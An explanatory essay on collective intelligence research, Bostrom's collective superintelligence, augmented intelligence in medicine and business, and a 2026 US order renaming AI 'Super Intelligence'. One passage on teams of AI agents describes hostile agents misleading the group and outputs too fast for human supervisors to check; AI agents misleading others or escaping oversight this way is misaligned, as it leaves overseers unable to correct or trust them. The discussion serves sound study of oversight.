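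A leader can usually tell the two terms apart by asking whether a claim is about a group's results or one system's ability. For example, "our platform forecasts sales better than your finance director" is a claim about the group if the platform averages the estimates of 200 sales staff, and about the system if the platform is a model that makes its own forecasts. The leader can check by running the forecast again without the staff, because software that only averages their estimates would have nothing to average.

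Malone says that in collective intelligence research it is "not cheating" to have people solve part of the problem, but it would be cheating in a test for ASI. An impressive result from a team of people and machines is therefore weak evidence of what the machine can do alone.

The check doesn't work when every member of the group is a machine, as in the ASI made of millions of copies that Genewein and colleagues imagine. The useful questions then are how many kinds of task the group handles and whom it outperforms.

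### Do groups have a general intelligence?

*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris, Malone and colleagues, 2010) reports two studies, with 699 people in total, that tested whether groups have a general intelligence factor like the one Spearman found in individuals.

In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip with limited resources and typed out a text. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A single factor, which the researchers named *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the next factor for 18%. In the second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, the figures were almost the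 same, at 44% and 20%.

The 43% is an average over five tasks, and the tasks differ a great deal. Squaring a task's correlation with the factor gives the share of that task's variation that the factor accounts for.

| Task in the first study | Correlation with the group factor | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 0.86 | 74% |
| Typing | 0.80 | 64% |
| Planning a shopping trip | 0.66 | 44% |
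| Moral reasoning | 0.42 | 18% |
| Brainstorming | 0.38 | 14% |

A factor that accounts for a seventh of the differences in brainstorming would be little help to a manager choosing a team to invent new products. The headline figure also includes some variation specific to single tasks. When Woolley and colleagues switched to a method that counts only the variation the tasks share, the figures for the two studies were 31% and 35%.

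The factor did predict performance on a new task, though. At the end of the first study, each group played checkers against a computer, and the groups' *c* scores correlated 0.52 with their results. Their members' average intelligence correlated only 0.18 with the results, which could easily be chance with 40 groups.

The paper became famous for its findings on what correlates with a high group score. Across both studies, the score correlated at 0.15 with members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with the cleverest member's intelligence. It correlated more strongly, at 0.26, with social sensitivity, which the researchers measured by asking people to guess emotions from photographs of eyes. The proportion of women correlated at 0.23, largely because women scored higher on the eyes test. Among groups that wore badges recording who was speaking, those with more uneven turn-taking tended to have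 a lower *c* (a correlation of −0.41). Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict the score.

None of these relationships is strong. Even the largest accounts for only about 17% of the differences between groups, and it may not be causal. Perhaps people share the conversation more evenly when everyone has something useful to contribute. If so, enforcing equal speaking time in a weak team might add bad ideas without improving the team's performance.

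The study also compares groups with other groups, so a team could have the highest *c* score of all 192 and still do worse than its best member would have done alone. Even if all the paper's numbers are right, they don't support calling a group superintelligent.

### The dispute over the group factor

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and found the evidence for a general factor weak. They objected mainly that this factor explains little of the variation on many tasks, as the bottom rows of the table show. They also suspected that some groups hadn't tried. A group that doesn't try does badly on every task, which makes the tasks look related even if they draw on different abilities.

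Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that their critics had misread the evidence and that the data did not support low effort as an explanation. They agreed that the measures needed improvement. The dispute about effort may not matter much to an employer, since a team that doesn't try is a bad team however psychologists classify the cause.

A more damaging objection comes from *Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2016), which found in three studies with 312 people that members' individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group IQ. Woolley's correlation of 0.15 means that it accounted for about 2%. Bates and Gupta also found no significant effect of turn-taking, social sensitivity or the number of women. If they are right, the "collective intelligence" of a small group is mostly the individual intelligence of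 its members, and a company should spend its money on recruitment rather than group dynamics.

*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) compared results from 19 samples. Twelve came from Woolley or her co-authors, whose attempts to reproduce the factor all succeeded. The other seven came from independent researchers, whose attempts all failed partly or completely. Bias could explain this pattern, but so could the number of tasks. The independent studies used only three to five each, while Woolley's teams used between five and eleven, and a general factor is harder to detect with fewer tasks.

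Rowe and colleagues also pooled the studies that had used *c* to predict a later task. The average correlation was 0.26, half of that found with the checkers game. For members' average IQ, the correlation was only 0.06 in the five samples that measured it. But earlier and larger bodies of research on group performance had found a correlation of 0.28 for average IQ, so it would be rash to conclude that a test of the group predicts better than tests of its members. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such relationships reliably.

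The largest reply to the critics is *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* by Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley and Malone (2021). It combines 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and finds strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. With that many groups, the original result no longer looks like a fluke of one small experiment. How a group worked together best predicted its score, followed by its members' skill and the group's composition. This gives individual ability a larger role than the 2010 paper did.

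The analysis of 22 studies did not end the dispute. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) objects that all 22 used the MIT team's own online tests and that the analysis left out published work by others, most of which disagrees. In its own experiment, with 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the results better than one. The two resemble a standard division of individual intelligence into accumulated knowledge and on-the-spot reasoning. Twenty-nine groups is a very small sample for settling this question, but the original team has since moved in a similar direction. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) analyses data from 22 studies, with the same number of people and groups as the earlier analysis, and supports a model with three factors: collective memory, attention and reasoning. The model is hierarchical, which usually means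 that a general factor sits above the specific ones, so it seems to refine the 2010 claim rather than retract it.

The kind of task may explain much of the disagreement. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison by Graf-Drasch and colleagues of earlier experiments, in which the single factor appeared only for problems with a clear route to one correct answer. On open-ended tasks, such as planning or settling a conflict, groups that did well on one task did not reliably do well on another. Most management work is open-ended, so a company that wants to know how good a team is should test it on the work it will do, and be sceptical of any single score for "team IQ".

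### When a group beats its best member

Groups usually do better than the average individual. Beating the best individual is much harder and depends on whether the group can tell who is right. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments in which pairs did better than individuals when the partners communicated their confidence accurately. Pairs of overconfident people made more errors after conferring. Confident members also tend to dominate a discussion, which helps only if their confidence is justified.

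A group that decides by majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. If three people make their mistakes independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. If instead one is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time, the vote is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker members sometimes outvote the strong one. The group would do better to follow its best member, if it knew who that was.

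The strong member could be an AI model and the other two its human colleagues, or the other way round. Giving everyone an equal vote is a poor way to run such a team. It works better to give each question to whoever has the best record on that kind of question. Current models have uneven abilities, so this will often be the model for one question and a person for the next.

Teams made only of AI agents have a different weakness. Genewein and colleagues observe that the specialists in today's teams are often the same general model with different instructions. Such teams tend to gain much more from working in parallel than from differences in expertise. Parallel work can still help a lot. If one copy has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 independent copies will solve it. This helps only if something can pick out the correct answer, as a proof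 checker can in mathematics. The 88% figure also assumes that the copies don't all share a blind spot, since extra attempts would then add little.

Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether a group of near-identical models can gain more than this. Research on scaling such teams suggests that the gain depends on how the team is organised and how easily the work divides, and that there is a trade-off between speed and the total cost of running the agents. A report that "a team of agents beat a single agent" is therefore hard to judge without knowing whether the single agent had the same computing budget. A team of ten that costs ten times as much as one agent and does only slightly better may not be worth the money.

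### Bostrom's collective superintelligence

Collective superintelligence is both a collective intelligence and a superintelligence. Pablo's *Collective superintelligence*, summarising Bostrom's 2014 definition, describes it as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". The members can be quite ordinary, because all the superiority may come from how they work together.

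Bostrom's 2014 definition does not cover organizations such as Toyota or the Government of India, though only one of his two 1998 reasons for excluding companies still applies. The first, that a company is not a single intellect, no longer matters because the 2014 definition requires only a system made of intellects. The second, that a person is better at things like conversation, still holds in a weaker form. A company can always send its best talker, so it need not be worse at conversation than a person. But it won't be much better either, because ten thousand colleagues can't make one person's next reply much quicker or wittier.

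Adding members to a group helps with work that can be divided, such as designing the parts of an aircraft, but hardly helps with a task that one mind has to do in one go. A company can therefore be far ahead of every individual in some fields and only as good as a good employee in others. Superintelligence requires a vast lead across many very general domains, so Bostrom seems right that firms and states don't qualify.

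The word "current" in Bostrom's definition also causes a problem. If a company is a cognitive system, it can't vastly outstrip every current cognitive system, because it would have to outstrip itself. The definition then excludes today's firms, however capable they are. It would also exclude a future collective superintelligence as soon as it existed, unless "current" means current when Bostrom was writing.

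Whether a group counts as a collective superintelligence depends heavily on the date of the groups it is compared with. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence includes tribes on the savannah among its early examples of collective intelligence. A modern state has an overwhelming lead over such a tribe in medicine, engineering, record-keeping and much else, so a writer who compared the two could defend calling the state a collective superintelligence. That claim would be harmless in a history book but misleading in a business plan, because investors will assume that the comparison is with other organisations today.

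### Could superintelligence emerge from a team of AI agents?

Genewein and colleagues treat large groups of agents as one of four possible routes from AGI to ASI. They start from human organisations, such as a research institute, which can solve problems that no single scientist could because its members divide the work and know different things. Copies of a single AGI could also divide work, so a fully automated corporation might do what no single agent could, even if none of its members became cleverer than a person.

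Such a corporation would also have an advantage over human ones because agents can exchange much more information, much faster. People exchange information slowly, so large organisations need layers of managers to summarise what is happening below them and pass it up. An AGI chief executive might almost literally talk to every employee. Alternatively, agents could trade services with one another with nobody in charge, using prices and auctions to determine who does what, and the market as a whole might solve problems that no participant understood.

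Specialisation could make the process self-reinforcing, because a group whose members specialise needs fewer resources for the same work and can use the rest to add members or specialise further. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have produced general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for food, even with every physics book available. They also think that groups might get well past AGI even if individual models never learned to form new concepts for themselves.

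The first obstacle is cost, because doubling the size of a group roughly doubles the computing power and electricity it needs. A larger group also needs more coordination. If every agent must be able to consult every other, 10 agents need 45 channels and 1,000 agents need 499,500, so a hundred times as many agents need about 11,000 times as many channels. Managers and hierarchies reduce that number, but they bring back the bureaucracy that fast communication was supposed to remove.

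Some work also has to be done in order. If each step in a tenth of a project depends on the one before, 1,000 agents can finish the project only about 9.9 times as fast as one agent, and even a million agents would be less than 10 times as fast. This limit is a problem for reaching ASI by adding agents, because DeepMind's standard requires a large gain in speed as well as better results.

Large groups of agents can also fail in ways that single systems don't. One agent's persuasive mistake may spread through the group, and a few faulty or hostile agents may mislead the rest. Human supervisors would have trouble noticing, since a large group working at machine speed would produce far more than they could read. Genewein and colleagues say that little is understood about how abilities emerge in such systems. Nobody yet knows for which problems adding agents makes a group more intelligent, or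 whether it uses computing power more efficiently than building one larger model.

The argument makes it plausible that a group of AGIs could outperform one AGI, and human history supports this. The case for superintelligence is weaker, because the human organisations in the analogy are not superintelligent. For the group to be superintelligent, the agents would have to gain much more from working together than people do. Faster communication might let them do so, though the similarity of the copies is a reason for doubt.

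### Checking a claim of "collective superintelligence"

A supplier could promise "collective superintelligence" in a brochure for a product that has nothing to do with superintelligence, such as software that lets 50 analysts answer questions together. The supplier might report that, in a trial of 200 forecasting questions, the average analyst got 60% right and the group got 75%, and conclude that the group was smarter than its members.

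That is true of the average member, but the buyer should also ask for the best member's score. If the best analyst got 78%, the company would have done better to ask that analyst. However, the best scorer may have been lucky, so a fair trial would use the first hundred questions to pick the analyst and the second hundred to compare scores.

The buyer should also ask how the same 50 people would have scored without the product, using a simple majority vote that a spreadsheet can count for free. If the majority vote got 74%, the software added one percentage point, or two questions out of 200, which could easily be luck. Most of the improvement would have come from asking 50 people instead of one.

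Even a large and repeatable lead over the best analyst and the plain vote would show only that the group is good at forecasting. Bostrom's definition requires a vast lead over every existing person, machine and organisation in many very general fields, and one trial on one kind of question can't show that. The product might still be worth buying, but an honest seller would call it collective intelligence and publish the three scores that the group had to beat.

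## Telling augmented intelligence from machines that work alone

Some software improves a group, for example by pooling fifty analysts' answers. Other software helps one person at a time, and suppliers usually call that augmented intelligence. The definition requires a person to stay in charge, which a supplier can easily promise but an outsider can't easily check. A clerk who clicks "approve" on four hundred of a program's decisions a day is only nominally in charge, unlike a surgeon who studies a scan and disagrees with the software's reading.

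### Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

The idea is older than the personal computer. The British psychiatrist Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, started from an analogy with muscle. A workman's own body supplies about a tenth of a horsepower, but with machinery he commands a thousand. An amplifier of thought with the same ratio, ten thousand to one, would give an ordinary person an IQ of a million. (IQ scores rank people against one another, so nobody should take the figure literally.)

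Ashby thought that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from many possibilities, and that a person can do a little of the selecting and leave the rest to something else. A gardener, for example, chooses a sieve, which then picks out the stones. In his main example, someone asks for an economy with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year, and a machine searches for an arrangement that meets these conditions.

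The length of the search would depend on whether the machine could choose each setting separately. If the economy had a thousand settings with a hundred possible values each, checking every combination would take far longer than the age of the universe. Choosing each setting separately would leave only 100,000 values to check, which would take little more than a day at one a second. Ashby expected that social and economic problems could be at least partly divided this way, which seems optimistic for wages, prices and employment, since each affects the others.

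"Intelligence amplification" is now a synonym for augmented intelligence, but Ashby's amplifier was much closer to a machine that works alone. Once a person has set the conditions and built the machine, it runs automatically.

The psychologist Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted the person and the computer to work together throughout. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer did the routine work in between. In 1957 he had kept a record of his own working hours, which he admitted was a sample of one, and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments to the same measure, and then saw what he needed in a few seconds.

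Licklider conceded that machines alone would eventually dominate thinking. He guessed that people would first have about 15 years to use their partnership with machines, but added that it might be 10 or 500.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. In his example, an architect uses a computer "clerk" to design a house on a hillside. The clerk redraws the site on a screen and calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, but the architect decides what to do about the window.

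Engelbart listed four ways of extending what people can do: physical tools, language, methods of working, and training. A company that buys an AI assistant without changing how its staff work or training them to use it has used only one of the four.

### Why doctors and businesses prefer the phrase

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, has used "augmented intelligence" in its policy since 2018. It argued then that the phrase suited healthcare better than "artificial intelligence" because it reflects "the enhanced capabilities of human clinical decision-making", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy*. The AMA now says in *Augmented intelligence in medicine* that the term focuses on AI's "assistive role" and emphasises that AI is designed to enhance human intelligence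 rather than replace it.

Doctors have an interest in not being replaced, but they also have to answer for what happens to their patients. *AMA says doctors should be at the forefront of AI* (Lagasse, 2025) reports that the AMA wants doctors to review and validate what AI produces. This oversight matters more now that over 80% of US physicians use AI in their work, about double the share in 2023.

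Business advisers like the phrase "augmented intelligence" for similar reasons. IBM states in its published principles that the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence, and the advisory firm Gartner describes augmented intelligence as a partnership centred on people. Staff are more likely to cooperate with a new system if they expect it to help them rather than replace them, and a firm that keeps a person in the process may have someone to catch mistakes.

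The phrase "augmented intelligence" can make automation sound milder than it is. The American Medical Association uses it for healthcare AI in general and abbreviates it to "AI". Its policy covers the automated decision-making systems that insurers use, which do not obviously enhance any doctor's intelligence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. In a trial with 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease, and no specialist checked its readings at the clinic. Such a system may be very good for patients, but it replaces a specialist's reading.

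Licklider wrote in 1960 that the people remaining in some large computer systems were there "more to help than to be helped", because they mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. He called these systems semi-automatic and did not consider them partnerships. An employee who spends the day typing in figures that invoice-scanning software can't read is in the same position.

The AMA's term describes what the designer intended, which can influence what developers build, but a buyer needs to know what the product does. The Keep the Future Human essay sets a stricter condition by including "guaranteed control" in its definition of such tools.

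### Checking the label

Four questions help to establish whether a product deserves the name.

| Question | Sign of augmented intelligence | Sign of a machine working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the task? | A person asks for help with a case | The software acts on each case as it arrives |
| Who can reject the output? | A named person with the time, information and authority to do so | Nobody, or someone who sees the result only afterwards |
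| How often do they reject it? | Often enough to catch most of the software's mistakes | Almost never, although the software makes mistakes |
| What happens without the person? | The work stops or gets worse | Very little changes |

Suppliers are least likely to have an answer to the third question. Suppose a lender's software makes 10,000 recommendations in a year, an audit finds that 500 were wrong, and the loan officers rejected 10. Even if all 10 rejections were justified, the officers caught only 2% of the mistakes. A higher rejection rate isn't necessarily better, because if they had rejected 2,000, at least 1,500 of those would have been good recommendations.

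A right to reject the output also helps little if people can't tell when to reject it. Sánchez cites studies in which people read medical images much less accurately when the software was wrong, and in which bad advice from a model misled even doctors trained in AI. This tendency to follow a machine is called automation bias. Much of the evidence comes from small or artificial studies, so it is unclear how strong the effect is in an ordinary clinic.

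A buyer can answer the fourth question by running last year's cases through the software alone and comparing the results with those the staff and the software achieved together. If the results are the same, the staff are adding cost without improving accuracy, though there may be legal or ethical reasons to keep them.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A Swedish breast-screening trial shows how the check works. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each woman's images. In the final results, published in January 2026, radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Both groups correctly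 cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so AI support did not increase the rate of false alarms.

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score.

The screening programme started the task by inviting women aged 40 to 74. But the software analysed the images before any radiologist did, and its score determined how many radiologists would read them.

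One test is whether a person can reject the machine's output. A radiologist can disregard an area the software marks. In ordinary Swedish screening, if either reader flags an examination, two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman, according to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. The software also produces a risk score, and a hospital should ask who can overrule it, because a low score means that no second radiologist looks at the images.

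The detection rates don't show how often radiologists reject the software's marks. To find out, a hospital that adopts the software would have to log each mark that a radiologist dismissed and check later whether the woman had cancer.

Without radiologists, the screening would have stopped, because a radiologist still read every examination. The trial had no group in which the software worked alone, so it doesn't show whether the software would have done better or worse without them.

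This is augmented intelligence for the radiologist who reads the images, but mostly automation of the second radiologist's work. The software reduced reading work by 44%. If standard screening takes two readings per woman, that leaves about 1.1, so on this rough calculation nearly nine women in ten had only one reader. Breast radiologists are scarce, so this reduction is a large part of the system's appeal.

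Hospitals can also use such software without removing a radiologist. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study in which two radiologists read every examination as usual, without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was high enough, the examination went to the joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement saves no reading time, but it fits the term "augmented intelligence" better than one that removes a radiologist.

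The 80.5% is the share of known cancers that screening found. The rest are "interval cancers", which were found later, before the next screening or within about two years. There were 82 of these with AI and 93 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Together with the percentages, these counts imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. So screening with AI found about 80 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards. Standard screening would probably have found some of the remaining extra cancers in a later round, in which case the AI gained valuable time. Others might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor unnecessary diagnoses.

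### Do people and AI do better together?

When the AMA adopted its policy in 2018, board member Jesse Ehrenfeld said that a clinician using augmented intelligence could deliver care "in a way that outperforms what either can do alone", HealthExec reported. He was claiming both that the pair does better than the clinician alone and that it does better than the machine alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call the first "augmentation" and the two together "synergy". They tested for both using 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

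On the measures the researchers used, people did better with AI than without it, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations.

The kind of task made a difference. When people chose between fixed options, such as whether a review was fake, person and machine together scored 0.27 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination scored 0.19 above. That gain rested on only 34 comparisons and could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is probably not due to chance.

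Who was better at the task mattered even more. The combination gained 0.46 when people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. Two experiments by the same team show the contrast clearly because they used the same design, the same participant pool and equally accurate software.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Either one right, if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
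| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

The last column gives the calculated score of a perfect judge who always chose whichever answer was right. Both groups had room to beat the software. The people classifying birds achieved most of that possible gain, while those judging reviews scored below the software alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the software.

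The case for buying augmented intelligence software is strongest when it outperforms the staff, but that is also when their judgement is most likely to make its results worse. However, in more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance, so the results provide little evidence about that alternative.

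Most of those systems were not generative AI, the kind behind today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover generative AI with a review that AI agents update as studies appear. By 26 October 2026 it contained 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but they again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

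The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates of the loss overlap, so the problem has not clearly become worse, but better models have not solved it either. The second estimate depends on just 171 comparisons, because few researchers tested the AI alone, and people checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The review accepts only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so it probably contains little about the models of late 2026. If those models are better than people at more tasks, combinations in which a person makes the final decision may do worse than the AI alone more often.

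One trial of difficult diagnosis was disappointing even by the easier standard. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez, who reviews the trial, warns that it is the only randomised one of its kind. Written cases are also easier for a model than real patients, who may forget to mention symptoms. AI has helped doctors more with spotting abnormalities. In a trial of 685 patients, software that highlighted growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found one from 40.4% to 54.8%.

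How an employer organises the work may matter as much as the choice of model. In the 2026 review, results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the studies behind the 2024 paper, found that most of them never told participants whether their decisions had been right. The studies that gave this feedback showed somewhat better combined results. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also got feedback and with losses when they didn't. These are associations between studies that differ in many ways, but feedback costs employers little, and without it a loan officer has little chance of learning when the software is wrong.

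### When an enhanced person would be superintelligent

A sufficiently enhanced human could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Most products labeled "augmented intelligence" are nowhere near this, and not only because they are too weak.

In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) distinguish enhancements from useful tools. An enhancement improves how well a person's own mind or body works, beyond what is normal, or gives the person a new ability. A calculator is only a useful tool, because it produces the right answer without making its owner better at mathematics. Erler and Müller use "intellectual augmentation" for both, so a product can augment people without enhancing them.

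By the same reasoning, someone who consults a superintelligent adviser is not superintelligent. A company that promises every customer a "personal superintelligence" would at most be supplying such an adviser. To become superintelligent, the customer's own memory, reasoning and judgement would have to far exceed those of the best human minds. The usual proposal for achieving this is a brain-computer interface, which connects the brain directly to a computer. Developers design these interfaces mainly for medical purposes, such as letting paralysed people control a wheelchair or a tablet by thought. Elon Musk hopes that they will eventually produce superhuman intelligence and so keep people from becoming obsolete, but Erler and Müller find it much less clear how this would happen.

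Some philosophers would reject the distinction between a tool and an enhancement. According to the extended mind thesis, a device can literally become part of someone's mind. Andy Clark, one of the philosophers who originated the thesis, says the device must be reliably available, its information must be easy to access, and the person must accept that information more or less automatically. If the thesis is right, a person with a good enough AI might be superintelligent without surgery.

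Clark's last condition conflicts with the check on the label, though, because someone who accepts a device's output automatically almost never rejects it. The more fully the device becomes part of the person's mind in Clark's sense, the less the person supervises it. The easiest route from augmented intelligence to a superintelligent human would therefore weaken the human control that the term is supposed to guarantee.

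### Who decides and who is accountable

Augmented intelligence requires a person to make the decisions, whereas a superintelligence might or might not make them itself. A superintelligent machine that only advised a hospital's doctors would fit both terms, but the doctors' role would have to change. By Yudkowsky's standard, nobody can reliably correct a superintelligence's estimates, so a doctor who overruled its diagnoses would make them worse on average, much as the people judging hotel reviews did worse than their software. The doctor could still decide the aim of treatment, for example by judging whether a patient would prefer a longer life or a more comfortable one. Licklider proposed roughly this division of labour, with people setting the goals and criteria "at least in the early years".

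Calling a system "augmented" also does not settle who is accountable for its use. A doctor who works unaided is responsible for the diagnosis. When the doctor uses AI, Sánchez notes, the developer, the organisation that installed the system and the person using it share responsibility. The AMA's policy calls the technology "augmented" but still addresses doctors' liability for AI as a separate topic.

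A firm might keep a person in the process mainly to have someone to blame. A fair rule would hold people responsible only for outputs they had the time, information and authority to reject. They also need the skill to spot errors. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors who had got used to AI during colonoscopies found growths in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. A single before-and-after comparison can't prove that the AI caused the decline, but an employer who relies on people to catch a machine's mistakes should occasionally test them without the machine.

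Brain-computer interfaces would make responsibility even harder to assign. Erler and Müller ask whether a user is fully responsible for a harmful command that their brain sent because of an automatic thought they could barely control.

Not every decision needs this much human involvement. Erler and Müller see nothing wrong with a man who leaves his retirement savings to a trusted adviser, human or artificial, because he would rather spend his time on other things. They are more worried about someone who makes serious moral choices on a machine's advice and can only repeat its reasons. A manager who dismisses an employee on an AI's recommendation, and can explain the dismissal only by citing that recommendation, has approved the decision without really making it.

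## Reading the word in official and company statements

Since 29 September 2026, the US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI. If an agency says it uses "Super Intelligence" to choose which tax returns to audit, readers can't tell from the phrase how good the program is or whether anyone checks its choices. Companies use the word to mean a distant goal, something they already sell or, more recently, AI in general.

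### What Executive Order 14434 requires

President Donald Trump announced the new name a week before he signed the order. In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Orwellian Effort To Force A 'Mandatory' AI Rebrand*, he complained that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that the replacement was already a technical term. Litt (2026), in *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, makes almost the opposite complaint, that the usual vocabulary emphasizes intelligence too much and artifice too little.

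"Artificial" here only means made by people, and artificial light is still real light. A superintelligent machine would be artificial too. "Super" describes a system's ability and "artificial" its origin, so neither word is a more accurate version of the other.

The order, which Hindustan Times printed in full, gives a different reason. It states that today's frontier systems do more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence and increasingly "amplify human ingenuity". A White House fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* likewise mentions new forms of human creativity. This language fairly describes augmented intelligence. A machine can amplify someone's ingenuity without exceeding it, as Engelbart's electronic clerk did for the architect, so the reason does not support the name "super intelligence".

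Under the order, agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits, and the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants, so a grant awarded in August for "AI" and its renewal in October for "SI" may pay for the same software. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), notes that the order puts no obligations on private parties and has no penalty.

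The order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* gives this as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that people define. The system must also perceive its environment, automatically turn what it perceives into a model, and use the model to work out options.

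On the four questions, this definition requires the intelligent thing to be a machine, accepts a single kind of task, sets no comparison group, and requires no evidence that the machine performs well. A bank's fraud detector qualifies even if it misses half the frauds. A proposed bill to ban superintelligence would also ban fraud detectors if a court read it with this definition.

Agencies have mostly complied, though Trump still sometimes says "AI". The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for AI, posted a notice that it was updating its communications, and the Pentagon renamed its digital and AI office. The departments of energy, labor and homeland security rewrote their websites, but traces of the old name remain, according to 72news.ru's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The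 Atlantic.

The word also appears in the names of new bodies. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force is a group of senior officials concerned with AI, including the vice president and the treasury secretary. A reader could easily mistake it for a unit that handles superhuman machines or for a branch of the spy agencies.

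On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. Arnold & Porter describe it as a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models. Signing it was not a claim that any of the six companies had built a superintelligence, although a careless press release could give that impression.

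### The legal definition that was due in November

The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to submit a proposed legal definition of "Super Intelligence". He also had to assess whether the new definition should modify or replace the legal definition of artificial intelligence, and propose matching changes to other laws.

No draft appears to have become public by early December, and it is unclear whether Kratsios delivered one. The order requires him to send the proposal to the president but doesn't require anyone to publish it, so the lack of a public draft is only weak evidence that he didn't. A draft wouldn't change the law unless Congress passed it.

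The content of the new definition could matter a great deal, because many contracts, grants and reporting rules rely on the current one. The current definition already covers frontier models, since they make predictions and recommendations, although Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* suggests that the new one may expand it to include frontier technologies. The greater risk seems to be that the new definition will be too narrow. The order asks for a definition that reflects the capabilities described in its opening section, which is about systems far beyond what anyone imagined in the 1950s. If Congress followed this literally when replacing the current definition, a crude program that screens job applicants might no longer count as AI, and rules written for AI might stop applying to it.

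State laws would presumably still use "artificial intelligence." A company that operates in several states could then have a product that is AI under state law, and whether it is also Super Intelligence under federal law would depend on the draft.

### Will the Securities and Exchange Commission make the term mandatory?

On the day the 60 days ran out, Trump criticised the Fox News host Shannon Bream for saying "artificial" on air. He wrote that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory". The SEC regulates what listed companies tell their investors, so Trump seemed to be threatening a rule about company filings. Bream still said "AI" the next day.

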